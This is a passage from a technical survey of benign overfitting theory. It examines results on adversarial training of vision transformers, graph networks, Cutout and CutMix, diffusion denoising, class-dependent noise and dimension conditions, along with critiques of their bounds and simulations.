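The upper bound is weaker than it looks. At the theorem's stopping time, of order $1/(\eta\epsilon\|\mu\|_2^2)$, the term that should make the exponential small is of order $1/(\epsilon^4\sigma_p^4d)$. The theorem also requires $d$ to be at least $n^4/\epsilon^4$, so this term is at most of order $1/(\sigma_pn)^4$. With $\sigma_p=1$ it is negligible, and the bound never comes close to $\alpha$. The data definition also mistakenly gives each example the signal of its observed label instead of its true one, so, read literally, no example is mislabelled.

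In simulations, Zhang and colleagues varied the number of examples from 2 to 20 and the flipping probability from 0.001 to 0.2, averaging over 20 runs. The boundary kept the form $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2=C$, and $C$ increased with label noise. Only the runs at flipping probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2 meaningfully test this effect, because at 0.001 and 0.01 even a run with 20 examples has an average of just 0.02 and 0.2 flipped labels, respectively. In runs that tracked attention during training, the share of attention on the signal fell at a flipping probability of 0.1.

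### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to cause a wrong prediction. Adversarial training prepares a network for such changes by training it on the worst ones within a budget $\tau$:

$$\min_W\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{\|\tilde x_{i,a}-x_{i,a}\|_2\le\tau\ \text{for all }a}\ \ell\big(y_if(W,\tilde X_i)\big).$$

Each training iteration searches for the most damaging change to every token, then takes a gradient step on the changed examples. The robust test error is the probability that some allowed change makes the network misclassify a new example, and the clean test error is the probability that the network misclassifies a new example without any change.

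Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, analysed this procedure for the transformer of Jiang and colleagues, with correct labels and equally strong noise tokens. They distinguish two cases:

- If $\tau$ is at most of order $\|\mu\|_2/\log d_h$ and $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above a constant, attention learns much as it does without an adversary.
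- If $\tau$ is larger but still at most a constant times $\|\mu\|_2$, the adversary cancels the updates that would separate signal from noise in the scores. Attention stays close to $1/M$ for every token, and the transformer behaves like a linear model. The theorem then requires $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ to be of order $1/\epsilon$ and takes $M$ times as many steps.

For a target loss of 0.01, the condition for the second case requires about a hundred times as many examples. Both conditions are sufficient, so the comparison does not prove that a linear model needs that much more data.

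In both cases the robust training loss falls to $\epsilon$, and the test errors satisfy

$$\text{clean error}\le\exp\!\big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\big),\qquad \text{robust error}\le\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2\Big(1-\frac{\tau}{\|\mu\|_2}\Big)^2\Big).$$

Since $d\,\mathrm{SNR}^2=\|\mu\|_2^2/\sigma_p^2$, the first bound depends on the ratio of the signal's length to the noise in a single direction. A value vector that has mainly learned the signal responds to it in proportion to $\|\mu\|_2$ and to new noise in proportion to $\sigma_p$. An adversary with budget $\tau$ can reduce the response to the signal by an amount proportional to $\tau$, so a budget of half the signal's length reduces the exponent to a quarter of its value.

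Zhang and colleagues also prove that any classifier has a robust error of at least 0.25 once $\tau\ge\|\mu\|_2$, but the true limit on $\tau$ is lower. The midpoint between $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ is $\|\mu\|_2/\sqrt2$ from each, so an adversary with $\tau\ge0.71\|\mu\|_2$ can turn a positive and a negative example with the same noise into the same input. Any classifier then gets at least one of them wrong, so its robust error is at least one half. Uniform attention lowers the limit further, because the adversary can shift all $M$ tokens while only one carries the signal. The linear model can withstand a budget of at most $\|\mu\|_2/(\sqrt2M)$. The upper bound on the robust error can therefore hold only for $\tau$ well below $\|\mu\|_2$.

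Their two-token runs fit this calculation, which puts the limit for uniform attention at $0.35\|\mu\|_2$. At $\tau=0.02\|\mu\|_2$, attention concentrated on the signal and the loss fell quickly. At $0.1\|\mu\|_2$, the loss still fell, but attention stayed nearly uniform and the value matrix grew the most. At $0.5\|\mu\|_2$, the loss did not fall. Zhang and colleagues link that failure to their result for $\tau\ge\|\mu\|_2$, but that result does not apply at $\tau=0.5\|\mu\|_2$.

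Less of the decomposition holds here than in ordinary training. The most damaging change to a token depends on the current weights, including their random starting values, so the updates leave the span of the clean tokens. Zhang and colleagues choose one changed copy of each token in advance and track the value vector's inner products with these copies. The changed signal and noise tokens are no longer perpendicular, so even the signal coefficient $\gamma$ becomes an inner product with cross terms. These terms are small compared with the signal's own contribution only when $\tau$ is small.

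In a larger simulation with 16 tokens and $\tau=0.05\|\mu\|_2$, the boundary between high and low accuracy again followed a curve of constant $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$. Zhang and colleagues then added noise to every pixel of images from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, treating the whole original image as signal. Clean and robust accuracy both rose with the number of examples and the SNR. The same happened with ViT-Base, a full-size vision transformer, though they trained only the queries, keys and values of its last attention layer and kept the pretrained features fixed.

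## Changing the inputs or the objective: graphs, CutMix and denoising

Adversarial training changes the inputs to make them harder to classify. Averaging over neighbours in a graph and mixing patches between images also change the inputs, but in ways that help a network learn the signal. A denoising objective changes what the network must predict. Each of these changes affects a particular term in the update rules.

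### Graph convolution

In some datasets the examples are nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations. A graph convolution replaces each node's input with the average of its own and its neighbours' inputs. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Neural Networks Provably Benefit from Structural Information*, apply this step before the smooth two-layer network of Cao and colleagues. Node $i$ has the patches $y_i\mu$ and $\xi_i$ and a correct label. Two nodes share an edge with probability $p_{\text{in}}$ if they belong to the same class and $p_{\text{out}}$ otherwise.

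A node then has about $D=n(p_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{out}})/2$ neighbours. The average of their signal patches is $\tilde y_i\mu$, where $\tilde y_i$ is the average label in the neighbourhood, approximately

$$\tilde y_i\approx h\,y_i,\qquad h=\frac{p_{\text{in}}-p_{\text{out}}}{p_{\text{in}}+p_{\text{out}}}.$$

If 95% of the neighbours share the node's class, $h=0.9$ and the signal keeps 90% of its length. The noise vectors point in unrelated directions, so their average $\tilde\xi_i$ is shorter than a single one by a factor of $\sqrt D$. The effective signal-to-noise ratio is therefore $h\sqrt D\;\mathrm{SNR}$. With $D=400$ and $h=0.9$, it is 18 times the original.

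The changes to the coefficients in one step become

$$\Delta\gamma_{j,r}=\frac{\eta\|\mu\|_2^2}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^n|\ell_i'|\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_{j,r},\tilde y_i\mu\rangle\big)\,y_i\tilde y_i,\qquad \Delta\rho_{j,r,i}=\frac{\eta\|\xi_i\|_2^2}{nm}\sum_{k\in N(i)}\frac{|\ell_k'|}{D_k}\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_{j,r},\tilde\xi_k\rangle\big)\,jy_k .$$

Here $N(i)$ contains node $i$ and its neighbours, and $D_k$ is the number of nodes in $N(k)$. The signal coefficient $\gamma$ never decreases as long as every $\tilde y_i$ has the same sign as $y_i$. A node whose neighbours mostly belong to the other class would decrease $\gamma$, like an example with a flipped label. The noise coefficient of node $i$ is no longer monotone, because it receives contributions of opposite signs from neighbours in the two classes. Huang and colleagues track the positive and negative contributions separately.

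Inserting the effective SNR into the threshold $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q$ would suggest a gain of $\sqrt D^{\,q}$, but this is too optimistic. Each noise vector now appears in the averages of about $D$ nodes, so the sum in the rule for $\rho$ has about $D$ terms, which can cancel the factor $1/D_k$. The shorter noise then helps only through the slope $\sigma'$, which depends on the smaller starting products. Repeating the take-off calculation gives

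$$\frac{T_{\text{noise}}}{T_{\text{signal}}}\approx h^q\;n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q\;\sqrt D^{\,q-2}.$$

In the earlier example with $n=1{,}000$, $q=3$ and an SNR of 0.05, the noise took off eight times sooner than the signal. With $D=400$ and $h=0.9$, the ratio rises from 0.125 to about 1.8, so the signal takes off first.

The theorem treats $h$ as a constant. If $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q\sqrt D^{\,q-2}$ is above a logarithmic factor, the graph network reaches a training loss of at most $\epsilon$ and a test loss of at most a constant times $\epsilon$ plus a term exponentially small in $n^2$. If $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is also well below 1, the same network without the graph memorises the noise and its test loss stays $\Theta(1)$. The graph therefore widens the benign regime by a factor of about $\sqrt D^{\,q-2}$. The abstract of the published version, *Quantifying the Optimization and Generalization Advantages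 of Graph Neural Networks* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), gives the factor as $D^{q-2}$, but the calculation above supports the smaller one.

The proof requires both edge probabilities to be at least of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$, which makes the graph dense enough that the averages $\tilde y_i$ and $\tilde\xi_i$ are close to their typical values at every node. For 1,000 nodes this means roughly 80 neighbours per node, and the number has to grow with the dataset, so the theorem does not cover graphs whose nodes have only a few neighbours. Read literally, the condition also excludes graphs with no edges between classes, which should be the easiest case.

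Huang and colleagues do not prove that the graph network fails below its threshold, and it might not fail there. A new node connects to training nodes, so its averaged noise consists almost entirely of noise vectors the network has trained on. A filter of class $+1$ tends to have positive coefficients for the noise of positive nodes and negative coefficients for the noise of negative nodes. If most of the new node's neighbours share its class, even the memorised noise moves the prediction towards the correct class.

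Their main simulation is consistent with this. It used $n=250$, $d=500$, $\sigma_p=20$, $q=3$, $p_{\text{in}}=0.5$ and $p_{\text{out}}=0.08$, with a random signal vector that gives an SNR of about 0.05. Both networks fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with the graph had a test error near zero. The quantity $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^3$ is about 0.03 without the graph, and multiplying it by $\sqrt D$ gives only about 0.27. The graph network succeeded even though this is below the threshold of 1, which could be due either to constants the theorem omits or to helpful memorisation.

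In a larger set of runs, with SNRs from 0.045 to 0.98 and 200 to 7,200 examples, the graph network reached perfect test accuracy over a wider range of settings. It also did better on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 2. That test again used an artificial graph, drawn with knowledge of the true classes, so it shows little about graphs that arise in practice.

### Cutout, CutMix and features of different rarity

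Image classifiers often train on altered copies of their training images. Cutout blanks out a random part of an image. CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image covers. Oh and Yun (2024), in *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning*, ask which features a network learns with each method.

Their data replace the single signal vector with several features per class. An example of class $y$ has $P$ patches:

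- One patch contains a feature $v_{y,k}$, a vector of length 1 that occurs in a fraction $\pi_k$ of the examples of its class. All features are perpendicular to one another.
- Another contains dominant noise, a Gaussian vector with standard deviation $\sigma_d$ in each direction. It also contains a small multiple of a common feature from a randomly chosen class.
- The other patches contain weaker background noise, with standard deviation $\sigma_b$.

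The network has one filter $w_j$ per class and a smoothed leaky ReLU $\phi$, whose slope is always positive. Apart from small terms due to the stray common feature, each filter has the decomposition

$$w_j^{(t)}=w_j^{(0)}+\sum_{y,k}jy\,\gamma_{j,y,k}^{(t)}\,v_{y,k}+\sum_{i,a}jy_i\,\rho_{j,i,a}^{(t)}\,\frac{\xi_{i,a}}{\|\xi_{i,a}\|_2^2},$$

with one coefficient for each feature and one for each noise patch $a$ of each example $i$. Under plain training, one step adds

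$$\Delta\gamma_{j,y,k}=\frac\eta n\sum_{i\text{ with }v_{y,k}}|\ell_i'|\,\phi'\big(\langle w_j,v_{y,k}\rangle\big),\qquad \Delta\rho_{j,i,a}\approx\frac\eta n\,|\ell_i'|\,\phi'\big(\langle w_j,\xi_{i,a}\rangle\big)\,\|\xi_{i,a}\|_2^2 .$$

Early in training, a feature therefore grows at a rate proportional to the number of examples that contain it, about $\pi_kn/2$. A noise patch grows at a rate proportional to its squared length, which is about $\sigma_d^2d$ for dominant noise and $\sigma_b^2d$ for background noise. Oh and Yun define three levels of rarity by comparing these rates. Common features grow much faster than dominant noise, rare features grow more slowly than dominant noise but faster than background noise, and extremely rare features grow more slowly than both. Even an extremely rare feature has to occur in well over $\sqrt n$ training examples, so the theorems do not cover features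 that occur in only one or two.

Plain training learns the common features first, then fits the remaining examples through their dominant noise. As it fits these examples, their loss derivatives shrink, and so do the updates for the rare features. Oh and Yun prove that the rare features remain unlearned for any polynomial number of further steps.

**Cutout** blanks out $C$ of an image's $P$ patches at random, with $C < P/2$, and averages the loss over all choices of patches. In the update rules, the loss derivative of each example becomes an average over the copies that still contain the patch being learned. With $P=8$ and $C=2$, 6 of the 28 copies lack the dominant noise but keep the feature. The network cannot fit these copies by memorising the dominant noise, so their derivatives stay large and it keeps learning the rare features. Cutout does not help with the extremely rare features,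 because the network fits the same copies sooner by memorising background noise, which Cutout cannot remove all at once.

Cutout does not prevent memorisation. One of the 28 copies lacks both the feature and the dominant noise, but by the theorem the network fits this copy too, which it can do only through background noise.

**CutMix** changes the loss itself. If $s$ of the $P$ patches come from example $i$ and the rest from example $j$, the loss on the mixed input $\tilde X$ is

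$$\frac sP\,\ell\big(y_if(\tilde X)\big)+\Big(1-\frac sP\Big)\ell\big(y_jf(\tilde X)\big).$$

Suppose example $i$ is positive and example $j$ negative. Setting the derivative with respect to the output to zero gives the best output, $f=\log\frac{s}{P-s}$. This output depends on how many patches come from the positive example but not on which ones. A network that relies on a single patch cannot produce such outputs, because its prediction changes abruptly when that patch moves.

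Let $z=\phi(\langle w_{+1},x\rangle)-\phi(\langle w_{-1},x\rangle)$ be the contribution of one patch $x$ to the output. The output is the sum of these contributions, so the loss is convex in them, although it is not convex in the weights. Oh and Yun prove that at the global minimum all patches from training examples of the same class contribute equally, whether they contain a common feature, a rare one or noise. For $P=3$, balanced classes and a number $s$ drawn uniformly from 0 to 3, minimising the loss numerically gives a contribution of about 1.4 per patch, with the sign of the label. An unmixed training example therefore has an output of about $\pm4.2$. A new example with an extremely rare feature still gets about $\pm1.4$ from its feature patch, while its unseen noise contributes little, so the network classifies it correctly.

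Under CutMix, the coefficients are no longer monotone, because the mixed examples push the common feature's contribution back down if it is initially too large. The proof therefore shows that gradient descent reaches a point where the gradient is almost zero, rather than following the coefficients step by step. It then shows that this point must be close to the global minimum. The gradient with respect to the weights combines linearly independent patch vectors, each multiplied by the activation's positive slope and by the loss's derivative with respect to that patch's contribution. If the gradient is zero, all these derivatives are zero, and since the loss is convex in the contributions, this happens only at a minimum. With ordinary ReLU, the slope can be zero, so the gradient could be zero even when one of these derivatives is not.

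The table gives the results, with the test accuracy that the theorems imply if the frequencies are 80%, 15% and 5%:

| | Plain training | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common features | learned | learned | learned |
| Rare features | not learned | learned | learned |
| Extremely rare features | not learned | not learned | learned |
| Test accuracy | 90% | 97.5% | almost 100% |

On examples with an unlearned feature, the network is right half of the time because the dominant noise patch contains a stray common feature from a random class. The network responds so strongly to common features that even a small multiple of one outweighs the unlearned feature. Without the stray feature, a weakly learned feature might still have outweighed new noise, as it does in the ReLU network of Kou and colleagues.

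Oh and Yun tested the predictions with those frequencies, three patches, 300 examples and $d=2{,}000$. Plain training learned only the common features, Cutout also learned the rare ones, and CutMix learned all of them almost equally. As expected, the response to the common feature under CutMix was not monotone. However, the order of learning speeds differed from the theorem's. With $\sigma_d=0.25$ and $\sigma_b=0.15$, the squared lengths of the noise are about 125 and 45, while the three features occur in about 120, 22 and 7 examples per class. The rare features were thus learned more slowly than the background noise, but Cutout still learned them. The separation between the methods therefore seems to need less extreme differences than the proof assumes.

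On CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 reached a test accuracy of 95.16% with plain training (which included random crops and flips), 96.05% with Cutout and 96.29% with CutMix. Oh and Yun also trained on a tenth of the training images and examined the errors on the rest, using a published score that is lower for images that are harder to classify. The misclassified images had an average score of 0.687 with plain training, 0.679 with Cutout and 0.670 with CutMix. They interpret this as evidence that the augmentations help with rarer features. However, the differences are small, and any method that corrects some of the easier errors would also lower the average score of those that remain.

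### Denoising instead of classifying

Cutout and CutMix still train a classifier. A diffusion model, used in many image generators, learns to remove noise from images without labels. *On the Feature Learning in Diffusion Models* (Han, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares classification and denoising on the same two-patch data.

Training takes an image $x$, adds Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and asks the network to predict what was added:

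$$x_t=\alpha_tx+\beta_t\varepsilon,\qquad L(W)=\frac1{2n}\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbb E_{\varepsilon}\big\|f(W,\alpha_tx_i+\beta_t\varepsilon)-\varepsilon\big\|_2^2 .$$

The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ set the amount of added noise, and the analysis uses a separate network for each amount. The added noise $\varepsilon$ is redrawn each time, but the noise vector $\xi_i$ is a fixed part of training image $i$, so a network can memorise it.

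An image of class $y$ consists of the patches $\mu_y$ and $\xi$. As in the transformer data, the two signal vectors are perpendicular and equally long, so a network with a plain square as its activation can tell the classes apart. The denoising network uses the same filters in both layers, and its output for a patch $x^{(p)}$ is

$$f_p(W,x^{(p)})=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m\langle w_r,x^{(p)}\rangle^2\,w_r .$$

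The classifier is the earlier two-layer network, but with the square as its activation.

If we average the denoising loss over $\varepsilon$, the part that drives learning is, for each clean patch $x^{(p)}$,

$$-\frac{4\alpha_t\beta_t}{\sqrt m}\sum_{r=1}^m\|w_r\|_2^2\,\langle w_r,x^{(p)}\rangle .$$

The rest is a constant and a term that limits the size of the filters. The gradient of $\|w\|_2^2\langle w,x\rangle$ is $\|w\|_2^2\,x+2\langle w,x\rangle\,w$. The first part adds a multiple of the patch to the filter, and this multiple does not depend on how strongly the filter already responds to the patch. The second part rescales the filter without changing its direction, so the initial weights $w^{(0)}$ no longer enter the filter with a fixed coefficient of 1. Han and colleagues therefore also have to track the filters' inner products with $w^{(0)}$.

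Early in training, the lengths of the filters hardly change. Half of the images contain $\mu_j$, and only one contains $\xi_i$, so each step adds about

$$\Delta\langle w_r,\mu_j\rangle\approx\frac{\eta\,\alpha_t\beta_t}{\sqrt m}\,\|w_r\|_2^2\,\|\mu\|_2^2,\qquad \Delta\langle w_r,\xi_i\rangle\approx\frac{2\eta\,\alpha_t\beta_t}{n\sqrt m}\,\|w_r\|_2^2\,\sigma_p^2d .$$

Both products grow linearly. Once they have outgrown their starting values, their ratio is about $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2/2$.

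In the classifier, the products instead grow by a fixed percentage per step early in training, as in the earlier worked example with a squared activation. The ratio of the growth rates is again $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2/2$, but now the difference compounds. If $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2=4$, the denoising network learns the signal about twice as strongly as each noise vector. In the classifier, if both products start at 0.001, then by the time the signal product reaches 1, the noise product has grown by a factor of $\sqrt{1{,}000}\approx32$, to about 0.03. If both had started at 0.000001, the signal product would be 1,000 times as large as the noise product at that point.

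Han and colleagues prove both behaviours:

| | Denoising | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Early growth | linear | exponential |
| Signal product divided by noise product | of order $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ | very large if $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is above one constant, close to zero if it is below a smaller one |
| End point in the theorem | a stationary point of the loss | training loss of at most 0.1 |

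The paper calls denoising "balanced", but the ratio of signal learning to noise learning is close to 1 only if $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$ is too. With $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2=100$, the denoising network, like the classifier, would learn mostly signal. Its ratio changes gradually with the data, while the classifier switches from one extreme to the other.

This contrast also depends on the activation. In the ReLU classifier of Kou and colleagues, the signal and noise coefficients grow in a fixed proportion too, which for a single noise vector is again of order $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The theorem therefore compares two objectives for networks with a squared activation and does not prove that signal or noise dominates in classifiers generally. It also assumes a dimension of at least order $n^7m^5$ and, for the denoising result, a bounded number of filters.

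The simulations used 30 examples with $d=1{,}000$. At $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2=0.75$ the classifier fitted its training data by learning the noise, and its test accuracy was about 50%. At 6.75 it learned the signal and classified all test examples correctly. At 3 it learned both to about the same degree. Signal and noise grow at equal rates at $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2=2$, which would put the boundary slightly below 3, but the noise products start out larger. The denoising network learned both signal and noise at every setting, in a ratio that followed $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$. Its products first grew linearly, then faster as the filters became longer, and finally levelled off.

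Han and colleagues also attached a patch of random noise to each of 100 images of the handwritten digits 0 and 1. When they scaled the digits down to a tenth of their brightness, the classifier learned mainly the noise, and its accuracy on new images was at chance level. At half brightness, it learned mainly the digits and classified new images almost perfectly. The denoising network learned both the digits and the noise at both brightness levels. A denoiser has to restore the whole image, including the noise patch, so learning the noise is not a failure as it is for a classifier. However, memorising one image's noise does not help it restore another's.

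## What the proofs assume, and how real networks compare

In nearly all the data models so far, memorising the noise in one example does not help to classify another, because the noise carries no information about the label. The theorems therefore predict harmful overfitting when the signal is weak. Large networks seldom overfit this way in practice, even on long-tailed data, where many examples are unusual for their class. Experiments by Feldman and Zhang in 2020 suggested that a network has to memorise unusual examples to reach the best possible accuracy. In *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Xu and Chen (2025) trace this conflict between theory and practice to the assumption that the noise has the same distribution in every class.

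### Noise that differs between classes

Their data have several classes, each with its own feature vector $u_k$ in place of $\pm\mu$. The feature vectors are perpendicular to one another and to the noise. The noise patch of an example of class $y$ is

$$\xi=A_y\,\zeta,$$

where the entries of $\zeta$ are independent and symmetric around zero, with variance 1. The matrix $A_y$ depends on the class, so examples of different classes can vary in different directions. In a plain-language summary, Xu and Chen give the example of photographs of rare birds, whose visual noise differs from that in photographs of common dogs.

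Such noise carries information about the label. Suppose that along some direction $v$ the noise has a standard deviation of 3 in class 1 and 1 in class 2. If a new example's noise has a component of 3 or $-3$ along $v$, class 1 is about 18 times as likely as class 2. A linear classifier cannot use this, because the sign is random, but a ReLU network can, with one filter along $v$ and another along $-v$.

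The decomposition itself hardly changes. Filters still move only along the feature vectors and the noise vectors of the training examples. If $q_{k,i}$ is the probability that the network assigns to class $k$ on example $i$, one gradient step changes the noise coefficient of a class-$k$ filter by

$$\Delta\rho_{k,r,i}=\frac{\eta\|\xi_i\|_2^2}{nm}\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_{k,r},\xi_i\rangle\big)\times\begin{cases}1-q_{k,i}&\text{if }y_i=k,\\-q_{k,i}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

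The difference appears on new examples. In the earlier proofs, new noise disturbed the filters of all classes equally. Here, the inner product of two noise vectors from classes $k$ and $j$ has mean zero and a typical size of $\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F$, the square root of the sum of the matrix's squared entries. A filter has mainly memorised noise from its own class. If class $k$ has $n_k$ training examples, the overlaps have random signs, so a class-$k$ filter responds to new noise from class $k$ in proportion to $\sqrt{n_k}\,\|A_k^\top A_k\|_F$. A class-$j$ filter responds in proportion to $\sqrt{n_j}\,\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F$. Xu and Chen call the squared ratio of the two the noise correlation ratio:

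$$\Gamma_{k,j}=\frac{n_k\,\|A_k^\top A_k\|_F^2}{n_j\,\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2}.$$

If all classes have the same noise and equally many examples, $\Gamma=1$ and the memorised noise does not favour the right class.

A feature patch activates the same filters every time, but each new noise vector activates a different set. Xu and Chen handle this with a new tool, which uses the singular values of the trained weights to show that at least a tenth of a class's filters respond to almost any new noise vector from that class. This step requires at least about $10n$ filters.

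Their theorem bounds the test error separately for each class $k$:

- If the feature is strong enough, the error is at most $\sum_{j\ne k}\exp\!\big(-c\,n_k^2\|u_k\|_2^4/(n_j\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F^2)\big)$. With equal noise in all classes, the exponent is the quantity $Q$ of Kou and colleagues, up to constants.
- If $\Gamma$ is large enough, the error on long-tailed examples is at most $\sum_{j\ne k}\exp(-c\,L^2\,\Gamma_{k,j})$. Here $L$ measures, in standard deviations, how strongly the active filters of an example's own class respond to its noise.
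- If both the feature and $\Gamma$ are too small, the error is at least a constant.

The second bound is narrower than it sounds. An example counts as long-tailed if the trained filters of the right class respond strongly to its noise, so the definition favours examples that memorisation helps to classify. One of the theorem's conditions also keeps $\|A_k^\top A_k\|_F$ within a constant factor of $\|A_k^\top A_j\|_F$. For classes of equal size this limits $\Gamma$, and the bound can approach zero only as $L$ grows. Memorisation helps here because all the examples in a class share the same directions of variation, so the result does not cover an unusual kind of example that occurs only once or twice.

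The bound also gets worse when another class gains examples, since $n_j$ is in the denominator of $\Gamma$. Xu and Chen suggest that this explains an earlier finding that discarding majority-group examples can lower the error on a minority group, though a larger upper bound does not prove that the error itself is larger.

In Xu and Chen's simulations, with five classes of 100 examples, $d=1{,}000$ and 100 filters, test accuracy rose with both the length of the feature vectors and $\Gamma$. At high $\Gamma$, accuracy was nearly perfect even when the feature vectors had almost no length, and it hardly depended on the number of examples per class, as expected, because equal class sizes cancel in $\Gamma$. They raised $\Gamma$ by enlarging the noise in a single direction. If each class has its own direction, the highest $\Gamma$, 1,400, requires a standard deviation of about 28 in that direction,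 compared with 0.5 in all others. Such a large component is closer to a second feature with a random sign than to noise, and it violates the theorem's requirement that the noise spread over many directions.

Researchers scored each real image in MNIST and CIFAR-10 by how much it adds to the squared size of its class's covariance matrix. Computing this score requires no training. The highest-scoring pictures were scrawled digits and hard-to-recognise objects. Removing them before training lowered accuracy more than removing low-scoring ones. This supports the view that unusual examples are valuable, though possibly for reasons other than the one in the theorem.

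Xu and Chen's result undermines inferences from the artificial data to real data, because the part of an image that the data model treats as noise may contain features that nobody has identified. The result does not refute the signal-noise method, since their proof relies on the same kind of weight updates, again keeps the loss derivatives of different examples within a constant factor of each other, and treats the earlier data as a special case.

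### Fewer dimensions than $n^2$

The $n^2$ condition keeps the overlaps between noise vectors small even if they all add up with the same sign. Karhadkar, George and colleagues replaced it with a dimension of order $n$ in *Benign overfitting in leaky ReLU networks with moderate input dimension*. Each of their inputs is a single vector,

$$x=\sqrt{\gamma}\,y\,v+\sqrt{1-\gamma}\;\xi,$$

where $v$ has length 1, $\xi$ has length about 1 and $y$ is the true label. (In this formula $\gamma$ is a property of the data, not a signal coefficient.) For a weak signal, $\gamma$ is about $\mathrm{SNR}^2$. Exactly $k$ training labels are wrong, and the network minimises the hinge loss.

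Some proofs write each filter as $w=a\,v+z$, where $z$ is the component perpendicular to $v$, and do not divide $z$ among the training examples. They bound the singular values of the matrix whose rows are the noise vectors, rather than each pairwise overlap. If $d$ is at least a large enough multiple of $n$, the length of any combination $\sum_i c_i\xi_i$ is within a constant factor of $\sqrt{\sum_i c_i^2}$. The noise vectors are therefore linearly independent, even if the overlaps for one example add up to a large total.

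The rest of the argument compares the lengths of weight vectors. A linear classifier that fits the correct labels through the signal and only the $k$ wrong ones through noise needs weights with a squared length of about $1/\gamma+k$. One that fits every label through noise needs about $n$. With $n=1{,}000$, $k=20$ and $\gamma=0.1$, these are about 30 and 1,000. Karhadkar and colleagues prove that gradient descent ends with weights at most a constant factor longer than the shortest perfect linear fit, after allowing for the number of filters, so the network must have used the signal. Their proof is close to that of Brutzkus and colleagues.

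If $\gamma$ is at least of order $1/k$ and $k$ is at most a small fraction of $n$, the error on correctly labelled new examples is at most $\exp(-C\alpha^2d/k)$, where $\alpha$ is the activation's slope for negative inputs. The error also has a lower bound of similar form, so it does not vanish when $d$ is a fixed multiple of $k$. The theorem therefore applies once $d$ is of order $n$, but if a fixed share of the labels is wrong, the error tends to zero only when $d$ grows faster than $n$.

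The theorem proves an error of at least $1/8$ only for $\gamma$ below order $1/d$. It proves nothing for $\gamma$ between $1/d$ and $1/k$. For data of this kind, the threshold of Frei and colleagues corresponds to $\gamma\approx1/\sqrt{nd}$, which lies in this range. The bounds also become vacuous as $\alpha$ tends to zero, so the result does not carry over to ordinary ReLU.

If the dimension stays fixed while $n$ grows, it falls below even order $n$. Park, Blöbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2025), in *Benign Overfitting of Two-Layer ReLU Networks in Fixed Dimension through Localized Initialization*, handle this case through their choice of initial weights. Their inputs are uniform on a sphere, and the outputs are bounded numbers whose average can depend on the input in any way. A small share of the neurons starts with Gaussian weights. Each of the others is initially active only on a tiny cap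 of the sphere, and this cap shrinks as $n$ grows.

Training is lazy, so the network closely follows a kernel method. Park and colleagues split the predictor, rather than the weights, into two parts. One part converges to ridge regression, a standard smooth estimator. The other consists of narrow spikes that fit the remaining error at each training point. If $a$ is twice the radius of the caps, the spikes have a root-mean-square size of at most $\sqrt{n\,a^{d-1}}$ on a new input. With 10,000 examples on an ordinary sphere ($d=3$) and $a=10^{-5}$, this bound is 0.001.

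As in high dimensions, memorisation is harmless because a new input hardly overlaps with what the network has memorised. The proof needs neither a large dimension nor a signal vector, and once both errors are small, it covers the rest of training. However, it does not capture feature learning, relies on an initialisation nobody uses in practice, and needs a training time of order $n^3$, up to logarithmic factors.

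### The simulations against the $n^2$ condition

Most of the published simulations do not satisfy the conditions of the theorems they accompany. The table compares several of them with the condition $d\ge n^2$, ignoring constants and logarithms. It also estimates how much the overlaps disturb the response to one example when all coefficients are about 1, for overlaps that all have the same sign ($n/\sqrt d$) and for overlaps with random signs ($\sqrt{n/d}$).

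| Simulation | $n$ | $d$ | $d/n^2$ | Overlaps, same sign | Overlaps, random signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, denoising | 30 | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Kou and colleagues, lowest dimension | 20 | 100 | 0.25 | 2.0 | 0.45 |
| Zou and colleagues, Adam | 200 | 1,000 | 0.025 | 6.3 | 0.45 |
| Oh and Yun, CutMix | 300 | 2,000 | 0.022 | 6.7 | 0.39 |
| Huang and colleagues, graphs | 250 | 500 | 0.008 | 11 | 0.71 |
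| Xu and Chen | 500 | 1,000 | 0.004 | 16 | 0.71 |

All six simulations agreed qualitatively with the theory, although in five of them $d$ is smaller than $n^2$, in some by a factor of more than 100. Several of the theorems require $d$ to be far larger than $n^2$. The last column suggests why the simulations still agree. If the signs behave as if random, the disturbance stays below 1 whenever $d$ exceeds $n$. The result of Karhadkar and colleagues suggests the same.

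These runs do not prove that order $n$ is enough for ReLU networks or for Adam. The authors chose the settings, and all the data are generated the way the theorems assume. Image datasets usually have more examples than dimensions, but none of these runs does.

### Training more layers, from larger weights

Most of the convolutional proofs train only the filters and keep the second-layer weights fixed. Shang, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Initialization Matters*, train both layers of the ReLU network on the two-patch data with correct labels. All second-layer weights start at the same value $v_0$, and the outcome depends on whether $v_0$ is above or below

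$$v_*=\frac{1}{\sqrt m}\Big(\frac{n}{\sigma_p^2d}\Big)^{1/4}.$$

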